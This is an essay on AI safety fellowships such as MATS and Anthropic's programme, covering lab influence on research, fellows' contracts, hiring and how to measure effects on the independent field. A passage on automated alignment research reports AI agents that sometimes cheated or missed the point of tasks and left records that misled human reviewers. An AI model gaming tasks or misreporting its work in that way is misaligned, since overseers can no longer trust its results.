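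Practical experience can also change what a whole team of mentors teaches. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefer those where they have an advantage over others, and check their progress with experiments.

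The team's choice of topics will spare its fellows years of unproductive work if it is right, but if it is wrong, many people will make the same mistake. The MATS fellows who have worked with Neel Nanda are by themselves equivalent to between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the field on Ryan Kidd's estimate, though some have presumably left. A field this small benefits from having some interpretability researchers whom the team did not train. Researchers outside the labs can also provide useful practical lessons, as the Oxford group did by testing autoencoders.

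Lab staff can also point out that much of the work is public. An independent researcher can use the circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic's fellows released to study a question Anthropic would not have proposed. Published tools make up for some of the labs' influence over topics, but mainly for people who already want to study how models work, and they are of little use to someone who wants to learn how to write a safety law.

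### A comparison with social media research

Nobody seems to have measured how lab mentoring affects the topics that safety researchers choose. Social media research is a useful comparison because scientists there also depend on companies for data, access and money. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for authors who had been funded by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of these companies, or collaborated with its employees.

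They found such a tie for 49 per cent of the articles recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules. Readers could have discovered a tie from the article itself in only 20 per cent of cases.

The researchers then grouped the articles into five topics by the literature they cited. Ties to companies were unusually common in work on the sharing of misinformation, which included many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were scarce in work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms. The misinformation group contained nearly twice as many articles as the platform dynamics group, although each received about half as many academic citations. In mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, ties were about as common as one would expect if topic made no difference.

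This pattern is consistent with companies steering scientists towards the faults of users and away from the faults of products, but the researchers could not establish the cause. The companies may have changed what some scientists studied, or supported people who were already interested in misinformation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) discuss the second possibility as "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. A company funds scientists whose work already suits it, the money helps them publish and advance, and the field shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. Lab mentors who pick fellows with interests like their own could have the same effect without pressuring anyone.

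A small group of scientists accounted for most of the contact with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years that each of 1,210 authors had received funding from or collaborated with each company, and the top 10 per cent of authors had 79 per cent of the total. Among academic editors, who help decide what gets published, 34 per cent had a tie to a company, compared with 21 per cent of authors. Senior safety researchers who mentor newcomers similarly help decide whose work goes ahead.

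The comparison has limits. An article counted as tied to industry if even one author had a recent connection to a company, including one whose platform the article did not mention. AI labs' involvement in fellowships is also much more open. For example, it is public knowledge that Anthropic pays Anthropic fellows. A social media company has an obvious reason to avoid research on the harm its product does, whereas AI labs often publish evidence that their models are dangerous. The social media results are a good reason to check safety researchers' topics for a similar pattern, but they don't show that one exists.

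### Who controls the results

A lab may also influence research through its contract with the fellow. Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS do not seem to have published the agreements their fellows sign, so it is unclear how long a lab could delay a paper, what fellows must keep secret or who owns their code. OpenAI's mentors at MATS tell applicants what kinds of output they expect, including software, but not who would own it.

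Some organisations outside the labs are more open about their rules. Neuromatch's *Publication and Presentation Policy* (2026) applies to all its programmes for early-career scholars, including one on AI sentience, and commits the organisation to open science. Universities often have rules for company-sponsored research. The University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* allow a delay of up to six months to register patents or other intellectual property, after which the university can publish. Students must retain the right to publish.

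Even the six-month delay under the Calgary rule would be hard on a fellow. It is longer than an entire placement at Anthropic, and a fellow who needs a job afterwards cannot easily wait that long to show employers a paper.

Rules on confidential information could matter more than a time limit. Researchers at Calgary need permission to disclose anything a sponsor gives them in confidence. OpenAI's example projects for MATS include studies that use data from its live products to build safety tests. OpenAI would have to protect its users' privacy, so other researchers might be unable to see the data or repeat the study, even if the paper appeared on time.

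No fellow appears to have said publicly that a lab delayed or blocked their work. This is somewhat reassuring, since hundreds of people have been through these programmes. But fellows who hope for a job or a reference have little reason to complain, and a confidentiality clause might prevent them from doing so. Some delays are also proper, such as when the MATS fellows who read models' hidden reasoning warned a company of a security flaw before publishing. If a mentor doesn't propose a topic because it seems too awkward, there is no paper for the lab to block.

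Food research shows why the contracts are worth seeing. Coca-Cola has sponsored scientists who played down the link between diet and obesity. Some of its research agreements gave the company rights over the data and might have let it keep unfavourable results from the public, according to The Conversation's *Corporations are funding health and nutrition research*. Steele, Ruskin, McKee and Stuckler examined such agreements in 2019 and found that researchers could negotiate restrictive clauses away, according to a summary by TABLE, a site about food systems.

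A newcomer who has just beaten thousands of other applicants to a fellowship is much more likely to sign the contract as offered than a professor whose other sources of money put them in a good position to negotiate. Steele and colleagues recommended that journals require authors to attach their funding agreements to their papers. The labs and MATS could go further by posting their standard contracts on their application pages, so that people can read the terms before spending 20 hours applying.

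## Why people who finish these programmes join labs or go elsewhere

Most placements last three to six months, and fellows need another income as soon as the stipend ends. Many would like to work at a lab, but where they go also depends on who is hiring then and how long they can afford to look.

### When the stipend stops

The field adds 500 to 1,000 jobs a year, based on Kidd's estimates of its size and growth rate. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and would produce 360 fellows annually if each were the size planned for summer 2026. Anthropic probably took on at least 150 fellows in 2026. These two programmes alone could fill the lower estimate of new jobs, and fellows from Astra, Pivotal and others are looking too. Competition is somewhat milder than this comparison implies, because people also leave existing jobs and some fellows return to a doctorate.

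Some independent employers are growing fast. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI and MATS were both doubling in size every year. In August 2026, MATS advertised for a recruiting lead to fill more than 40 jobs a year (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026), though many jobs at MATS involve running the programme or managing other people's research. But the field is still too small to offer many alternatives. Kidd points out that someone rejected by Google can apply to another big technology company, whereas a rejected safety researcher may find nothing comparable.

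Timing favours employers that already know the fellow. According to Kidd, interviews at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take three to six months, so someone who starts applying at the end of a four-month fellowship could still be waiting for an answer months later. A lab that has supervised the applicant presumably needs less evidence to decide, although Anthropic does not say when it makes offers to its fellows. MATS's extension of 6 to 12 months gives people time to apply to slower employers, such as universities and governments.

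A mentor's reference is most useful with employers who know the mentor. Kidd said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that employers also often ask MATS whom to hire, and that it recommends fellows who did well at checkpoints such as the mid-programme research plan. After interviewing employers in 2025, MATS proposed standardised mentor evaluations. These could help a nonprofit compare fellows who had different mentors, and so reduce the advantage of a lab that has seen one of them work.

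Pay varies widely among nonprofits. In January 2026 Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000. He believed that METR offered more than $300,000 for most of its jobs, while FAR.AI paid research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though it might have raised its pay since. These figures were his impressions, not published salaries. If they are right, an Anthropic fellow, whose stipend is worth about $200,000 a year, would take a pay cut to join FAR.AI but not METR. Labs also give their staff shares, which nonprofits cannot match.

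Foreign fellows need an employer willing to sponsor a visa. Anthropic sponsors visas for its permanent staff, but a researcher on a personal grant usually has no employer to sponsor one. This may lead some people who would prefer to work independently to join a lab.

Many independent researchers live on such grants, from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. Kidd says that MATS counts them among the alumni it reports as working in the field, and he considers grant funding a perfectly good outcome. It can be, but a researcher with six months of funding soon has to look for money again. Founders face the same problem. Kidd told Haimes that funders often give a new nonprofit three to six months of money, which is about the length of a fellowship, and by the end founders need results to show in their next application.

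### Whom safety organisations want to hire

In winter and spring 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews for MATS, asking senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts what kinds of researcher they needed. Each interview lasted 30 to 120 minutes. The team promised anonymity and published a synthesis, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view. The results cover only technical research because the team doubted it had heard from enough governance organisations.

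The interviewers sorted researchers into three types. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda in the interviewers' view, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors link theory to experiment and may open up a new line of research, as Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger have done. Amplifiers understand the research but are most valuable for managing people and projects.

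| Who is hiring or funding | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical nonprofits and companies with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical nonprofits and companies with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to work through it. They also expected excellent software skills, because a weaker programmer can get lost in a lab's huge codebase. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's idea, so they had little use for a second person with a big idea. University researchers also wanted iterators most, but valued connectors more than the labs did.

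Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established areas, including the research agendas of MATS mentors. A grant therefore gives less freedom than it seems to, because a researcher who leaves a lab mentor's stream to work alone may get funded most easily by continuing the mentor's research.

Many interviewees wanted about 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness in the interviews if the aim is to enlarge the independent field. Kidd counts Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland among the connectors who came through MATS. Both founded organisations that now employ other people, so no employer would have advertised their jobs beforehand.

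### The shortage of managers

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team responded to the 2024 findings by saying that the team most needed to hire managers. yams thought this was consistent with the findings, because each manager lets a team take on 5 to 10 more iterators, so a team needs far fewer managers than researchers.

Kidd has since emphasised this shortage more, predicting to Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that amplifiers would become the most wanted type within a year or two, as AI tools lowered the technical skill that research requires. He told Haimes that nobody had a good way of training them. Startup founders had more programmes to choose from, and few MATS alumni had gone into this kind of work. Many amplifiers seem to be former researchers who found they preferred working with people, as Kidd did after his physics doctorate. He runs an organisation full of amplifiers,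 so he may overrate them, but the employers MATS interviewed in 2025 also complained about a lack of supervisors.

The shortage of managers matters a great deal if fellowships mostly train people to run experiments. Suppose a nonprofit has 15 staff and two leaders who have no time to supervise anyone else. It cannot use another experimenter, however good, until it finds a third leader. Labs are also short of managers, but some give each manager far more people, and they can attract experienced managers with higher pay. Training more experimenters without more managers is therefore likely to help labs more than it helps growing nonprofits.

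By yams's ratio, ten new managers at growing nonprofits would make room for 50 to 100 researchers if donors paid the salaries. New experimenters would make room for others only once some of them were ready to lead. A programme that wanted to enlarge the independent field might therefore do well to give some places to future managers. It would have to assess them differently, because a manager's results show up in other people's work and a four-month research project reveals little about how well someone manages. MATS's new track for people who want to found organisations or run programmes may help.

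Haimes also raised an objection he had heard from a friend, that the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers". Kidd replied that an iterator is more than an assistant. He considers his own doctoral research in quantum physics iterator's work, because he devised and tested his own hypotheses without inventing a new branch of physics. He added that heads of research teams tell him they have more ideas than people to test them.

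Haimes, who works with the research organisation Apart Research, has met one or two MATS alumni who were strong technically but weak at forming and testing hypotheses. One or two people out of hundreds are little evidence about MATS, but the skill they lacked is becoming more important because AI agents can increasingly do the rest of the research.

### What automated research means for junior jobs

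*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and so helped to show how much of a fellow's usual work AI agents can do.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tackled one failure at a time. Four surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the score for the other four to learn from. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general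 abilities.

The score measured the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. Raising a model from 40 to 70 on a 100-point test, for example, would close half the gap. The researchers combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

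For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding processors, compared with $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours.

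The contest favoured the agents, which submitted roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, while the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores will also somewhat overstate how good that method is. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human idea 20 per cent, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

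Another experiment in the study is more worrying for junior researchers. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. The agents didn't need to be very original either. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique. Varying a known technique and measuring the result is also a sensible first project for a fellow with four months to produce a paper.

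AI agents are less reliable when success is hard to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Arcadia Impact described three automated projects that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the records often got a false impression of what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated or missed the point of the task.

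Checking such work is a job for people, but it is hard to give to a beginner. Researchers usually learn to spot misleading results by running many experiments themselves, and agents can now run those experiments cheaply. If employers stop paying juniors to run them, the shortage of supervisors could get worse in a few years.

Experiments that take less effort to run could also create work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study that also drew on the Anthropic fellowship, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. A fellow who can manage 20 agents well could pursue one that would otherwise wait. Kidd thinks young people may have an advantage because they have used the newest tools constantly, and he says some companies now allow AI in their coding interviews.

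Still, the most likely result is fewer junior jobs in routine experimental work. This may happen sooner than the two to five years predicted by the employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025, since the agents' results came less than a year later. The change could affect small nonprofits as much as the labs, because Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and a group of four with little money may use it instead of hiring a fifth person. Fellowships could prepare people for this by having them design tests and check agents' work, while leaving them enough time to run some experiments themselves.

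### Does charity pay for the labs' recruitment?

Some people in the field object that training programmes spend charitable money on preparing staff for very rich companies. The objection does not apply to the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, which the labs fund, but it does apply to MATS, which depends on donations.

Anthropic's own programme gives a rough idea of what such preparation is worth. Anthropic spends about $127,000 on each fellow's stipend and research budget and hires more than 35 per cent of fellows, so it spends up to $360,000 per hire. Much of that pays for research that Anthropic wants anyway. When a lab hires a MATS fellow, donors have already covered most of the equivalent costs. MATS therefore subsidises the labs' recruitment, but nobody can say by how much without hiring figures.

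MATS's selection of fellows strengthens the objection. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people rather than those it could improve most, hoping they will soon lead research and help others into the field. But the best applicants are also the most likely to have found a lab job without MATS, and if they join a lab, most of the people they later supervise will probably work there too. Some return as MATS mentors, as Nina Panickssery did, which restores part of the benefit.

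Labs could answer the complaint by repaying what MATS spent on each fellow they hire. A 12-week placement costs up to $67,200 plus housing, far less than a junior engineer at a lab earns in a year. The disadvantage is that MATS would then earn money whenever a fellow chose a lab over a nonprofit.

A second objection is that people who join a lab to work on safety may end up making its models more capable. Few such cases appeared in MATS's 2024 alumni survey, which is evidence against a large shift to capabilities work, though more than half of the alumni did not reply. Anthropic has published no comparable data on its fellows.

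Counting people who change teams may miss part of the problem. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, reminded Kidd that training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and then helped make chatbots commercially useful. Kidd went further, saying that "all safety work is capabilities work", though he thought somebody else would soon have developed the feedback technique anyway. If Kidd is right about safety work in general, a researcher could speed up AI development while staying on a safety team or at a nonprofit, so the objection applies to nonprofits as well as labs.

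People who defend moves to the labs argue that research there can change the models the public uses. In the automated research study, for example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. No outside group could have tried this without Anthropic's cooperation, because the early version was not public.

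The argument is weaker for other subjects. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that interpretability researchers do excellent work on models anyone can download, while studies of how weak models can supervise strong ones benefit more from access to the newest models. Working at a lab also doesn't guarantee influence over it. By Olson's count, a new recruit joins a small minority in a company with many other priorities.

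Defenders also say the independent field has too few jobs for everyone who finishes a programme. Kidd thinks the best people can always find a job, and that employers have the money to hire but cannot find enough applicants who meet their standards. Both can be true, since most of the unfilled jobs require experience that recent fellows lack.

But a lack of independent jobs cannot be the whole reason people join labs. Most scholars in MATS's spring 2024 extension wanted to work at a frontier lab, even though the labs were hiring almost none of them at the time. When some labs later expanded their safety teams, many such people already wanted to join and had only been waiting for an opening.

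## Measuring the effect on the independent field

Anthropic hires more than 35 per cent of its fellows, but this figure does not show whether its programme has made the independent field larger or smaller. That also depends on what the fellows would otherwise have done, including the ones Anthropic does not hire.

### A formula and an example

A programme's effect on the independent field is the number of fellows who work there afterwards, minus the number who would have worked there at the same date without the programme:

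Change in the independent field = N × (I₁ − I₀)

The programme changes the number of people in the independent field by N × (I₁ − I₀), where N is the number of fellows, I₁ is the share of them in the independent field after the programme, and I₀ is the share who would have been there without it. The change for the labs is N × (L₁ − L₀), where L₁ and L₀ are the shares working at frontier labs with and without the programme.

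The conversion rate is part of L₁ and does not appear in the first formula. It only sets an upper limit on I₁. For example, if the sponsoring lab employs 35 per cent of the fellows, at most 65 per cent can be in the independent field.

Suppose a programme has had 200 fellows and the lab has hired 35 per cent of them, or 70 people. Those two numbers are close to Anthropic's. The rest of the example is assumption. Suppose 30 per cent of the fellows, or 60 people, now work in the independent field, and consider two guesses about where they would have been without the programme:

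| | 20% would have been in the independent field anyway | 45% would have been there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| In the independent field after the programme (assumed) | 60 | 60 |
| There without the programme (assumed) | 40 | 90 |
| Change in the independent field | +20 | −30 |
| Change if a fifth of the 70 people hired later leave for independent work (assumed) | +34 | −16 |

If 30 per cent of a programme's fellows go on to work in the independent field, the programme enlarges that field if fewer than 30 per cent would have worked there anyway, and shrinks it if more would have. The lab could advertise the same conversion rate in either case.

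The last row adds 14 people who return from the lab. This overstates the programme's effect, because some fellows would have joined the lab and later left it even without a fellowship. If the lab would have hired 30 of the 200 anyway, and a fifth of those 30 would have later left for independent work, then 6 of the 14 returns would have happened without the programme and only 8 would be due to it.

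On the same assumption, the lab gains 40 people before anyone leaves. If all of them work on safety and no fellows join other labs, the pessimistic case adds 10 people to safety research overall while taking 30 from the independent field. That result would please a donor who only wants more safety research, but not one who wants people outside the labs to check the labs' claims.

A headcount on a single date also misses changes in timing. This matters for a programme like MATS, which by Ryan Kidd's account mostly speeds people up. A fellow who would otherwise have joined a nonprofit a year later has given the independent field an extra year of work, but a headcount after three years would show no difference. Adding up each person's years of independent work over a fixed period would include that extra year.

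### Problems with the published figures

Programmes know N and could find I₁ by checking where their former fellows work, but most rely on voluntary surveys. Fewer than half of MATS's alumni answered its 2024 survey, so the share of all alumni doing alignment research could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS describes them as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and sensibly treats their answers as an upper limit on its impact. In its recruitment notices, however, MATS gives percentages without this warning.

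In the same survey, MATS classed 106 of the respondents by employer. It counted about 95 per cent of them as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters must be in both categories. An Anthropic safety researcher could reasonably count as both. But the lab figure is hard to believe, because it includes all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort's extension, who had barely finished the main programme. It therefore can't be used as the missing count of alumni working at labs.

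I₀ is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what a fellow would have done without the programme. Programmes usually ask the fellows themselves. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. New skills may let a fellow do research they could not have done before, whereas a better CV or reference may only put them ahead of an equally good applicant for the same job.

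Fellows may also misjudge their own alternatives. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. People with that much determination might well have found another route into AI safety research.

Short follow-ups add to the uncertainty because they miss later moves to a lab, such as Sara Price's. They also miss fellows who spend two years at a lab and then join a nonprofit.

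Programmes also compete for the same people, which makes their effect harder to measure. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10 per cent had gone on to another fellowship and, provisionally, that around 80 per cent were still working in AI safety. If two programmes count the same person as a success, adding their totals counts that person twice.

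Overlap between programmes also affects the counterfactual. If Anthropic had rejected a certain fellow, MATS might have accepted them, so closing either programme alone might change little, while closing both could keep that person out of the field. A funder deciding whether to renew one grant needs to know the effect of closing that programme alone, but assessing how the labs' programmes have changed the field as a whole requires knowing their combined effect, which no single programme can measure.

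The formula also leaves out the mentors' time. MATS planned for 100 mentors in summer 2026. If each gave one day a week for 12 weeks, that would total nearly five years of working time, perhaps half of it from the independent field. The 120 fellows would have done about 28 years of work in the same period, so the exchange is probably worthwhile. But the mentors' time is much scarcer, and a nonprofit's research director might have used those days to supervise permanent staff.

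A fellow who gets a job at a nonprofit may displace an applicant who would have done it equally well, leaving the nonprofit no larger than it would otherwise have been. Even accurate values of I₁ and I₀ for every fellow would therefore not show the effect on the independent field. Displacement is most likely for junior posts, which attract many good applicants, and less likely for the management posts that employers struggle to fill.

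### People who just missed other fellowships

None of the main AI safety programmes appears to have published a comparison between its fellows and the applicants it rejected. Funders in other sciences have made such comparisons. Researchers often compare applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. If a committee ranks 100 people and can fund 20, the 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, so a later difference between people in those positions is likely to come from the award.

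In the largest of these studies, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 110,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who won an early-career grant, 26 per cent later won another, compared with 15 per cent of those who were rejected. Among applicants near the cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. An AI safety programme that compared its fellows with all its rejected applicants could overstate its effect several times over.

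Traag and colleagues also found that much of the remaining advantage arose because funded researchers were more likely to apply again. An earlier study had found a bigger effect. Williams reported in *Study*, a news article for The Scientist, that applicants just below the line for one early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. Rejection itself may discourage people. If so, comparing accepted and rejected applicants measures the harm of rejection as well as the benefit of acceptance, and so exaggerates the difference between having the programme and not having it.

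*Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring who stays in a field. It examined the Dutch Rubicon grant, which pays for up to two years of research abroad soon after a doctorate. The main analysis covered 873 applicants near the cut-off. Five years after applying, 14 per cent of the unfunded applicants had stopped publishing, compared with 6 per cent of the funded ones.

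That large apparent benefit shrank once the researchers allowed for the applicants' ranking. They estimated that the grant reduced the share who stopped by 5.7 percentage points, or by 0.8 points after also adjusting for gender, discipline and earlier publications. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The second is compatible with anything from a 9-point reduction to a 7-point increase, so it does not rule out a useful effect. When the researchers included people further from the cut-off, one version of the analysis found a significant reduction of 6.5 points. Non and colleagues concluded that unfunded applicants probably found other ways to start an academic career.

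The cut-off method fails when selectors often depart from the ranking. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) found that it failed at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about one in eight funding decisions did not follow the order of the scores. In a sample of 14,276 people, they instead matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar scores and backgrounds. The fellowship raised the chance of later winning an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

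Matching can only adjust for recorded differences. If NIH staff favoured people whose promise the scores did not reflect, some of the apparent benefit was due to good selection. Heggeness and colleagues also relied on NIH records of later funding, so they could not distinguish a scientist who moved to a company from one who gave up research.

Fellowships may have more effect on how much people publish than on whether they stay. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship led to about one more publication over five years, an increase of about 20 per cent. But Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council and found that successful applicants later won more research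 income but did not publish more. Successful women's work was, however, cited more than the work of unsuccessful women.

Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere, which makes sense when comparing an award with no award. Excluding such applicants from a study of AI safety fellowships would be a mistake, because a rejected applicant who joins another programme is a good example of what a fellow might have done instead.

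In these studies, the estimated effect of an award on staying or advancing in research ranges from almost nothing to about 6 percentage points, or 12 people in a group of 200 fellows. AI safety fellowships could well have a larger effect on people from outside the field. The medical and Dutch researchers already had doctorates and could look for other research posts, while a software engineer who misses out on a fellowship may keep their current job. A small effect is more plausible for applicants who have already done safety research.

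### AI researchers who move to industry

The best evidence on the pull of a highly paid private employer comes from AI itself, as studies of fellowships in medicine offer little evidence about it. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares people whose first paper at ICLR, a leading AI conference, was accepted with similar people whose papers were rejected after comparable reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points within a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Among students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points by the third year.

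Most safety fellowships also aim to produce a paper, and these results suggest that papers help big companies find and recruit people more than they help universities keep them. A programme run entirely by a nonprofit could therefore send people to the labs by helping them publish. Among female students and postdocs, however, an accepted paper raised the chance of holding a tenure-track post one to two years later by 7 percentage points, with no lasting increase in moves to the six firms.

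The six firms include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the authors in the comparison first submitted between 2017 and 2020. The labs' recruitment of safety researchers may work differently, but the labs, like the big firms, offer very high pay and large amounts of computing power.

Researchers who move also publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after joining a top firm, people published about 57 per cent fewer papers, and 46 per cent fewer AI papers, than they would have if their output had followed that of researchers who took tenure-track posts. Those who joined firms had been publishing unusually fast beforehand, perhaps in the hope of being hired, so the true effect may be smaller. They also became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper.

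Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found much the same using different data. They linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found that people who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. Their pay rose by 63 per cent relative to that of similar academics who changed universities. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Safety research is unusual in that most of it probably still happens outside the labs.

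If safety researchers behave in the same way, a fellow who joins a lab will publish less than one who joins a university, but will still publish. The independent field would therefore lose the researcher but only some of their public research. The labs' safety teams may publish more than other corporate researchers, since they often want other companies to copy their methods. Nobody seems to have compared safety researchers' output before and after labs hired them.

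When a professor leaves, the damage may come years later. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors was associated with nearly 5 per cent fewer students founding AI companies, and with 20 per cent less early funding for the companies students did found.

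The losses followed departures four to six years before the students graduated, and more recent departures had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that students who arrived after a professor had left missed the chance to learn from them. They found little support for several other explanations, such as problems in the local economy. Founding a company is a different outcome from becoming a safety researcher, but both depend on having someone to learn from. In the formula, a professor who moves to a lab counts as one lost researcher, but the real loss could include several students who never enter the field.

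### How many people leave the labs

The example assumed that a fifth of the fellows a lab hires later leave for independent work. Data on staff turnover suggest that this is too optimistic, at least in the first few years. The venture capital firm SignalFire looked at people whom AI companies had hired between 2021 and early 2023 and calculated how many were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. More recent figures, from the data company Zeki, compare how many research and advanced engineering staff joined each company with how many left. Fortune (2026) reported these:

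| Company | Staff still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22, in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7, in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3, in 2025 |

At Anthropic's rate, 14 of the 70 fellows in the example would leave within two years. All 14 would have to join the independent field to match the number of returns assumed in the example. If a quarter did, the field would get back three or four people. More would leave later, and at OpenAI's rate 23 would leave within two years. These rates cover all kinds of staff, so safety researchers may stay longer or leave sooner.

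Zeki's ratios show which labs are growing, but they are a poor measure of how many people leave. Anthropic's ratio could be high because few people leave or because it hires many. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, but the lab still gained more people than it lost.

Many people who leave a lab go to another one. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and that for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI (Axios, 2026, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*).

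Safety researchers, too, often simply move from one lab to a competitor. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic after the Superalignment team broke up. Fortune named Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, and he later co-wrote Anthropic's study of automated alignment research.

Some people leave the labs for the independent field, and a few have had a large effect on it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led ARC's evaluations work, which became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, co-founded the AI Futures Project.

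These founders show that someone who spends a few years at a lab can contribute more to the independent field than someone who never left it. They may return with management experience, which nonprofits badly need, and knowledge of how labs make decisions. But none of the three joined a lab through one of today's fellowships, and people remember founders more readily than the many who stayed at a lab or moved to a rival. There seems to be no public count of safety researchers who have left labs for nonprofits, universities or governments.

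### A study that programmes could run

A programme could estimate its effect by comparing what accepted applicants and narrowly rejected ones do in the three years after the decision. It would not have to change how it selects fellows. It already has everyone's application, and for older cohorts the three years have passed.

MATS is a good candidate for this kind of study. In the summer 2026 round, its mentors ranked 63 applicants who did not receive an offer. They are a much better comparison group than the roughly 2,000 others. Within each stream, researchers could compare the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with the highest-ranked applicants who did not.

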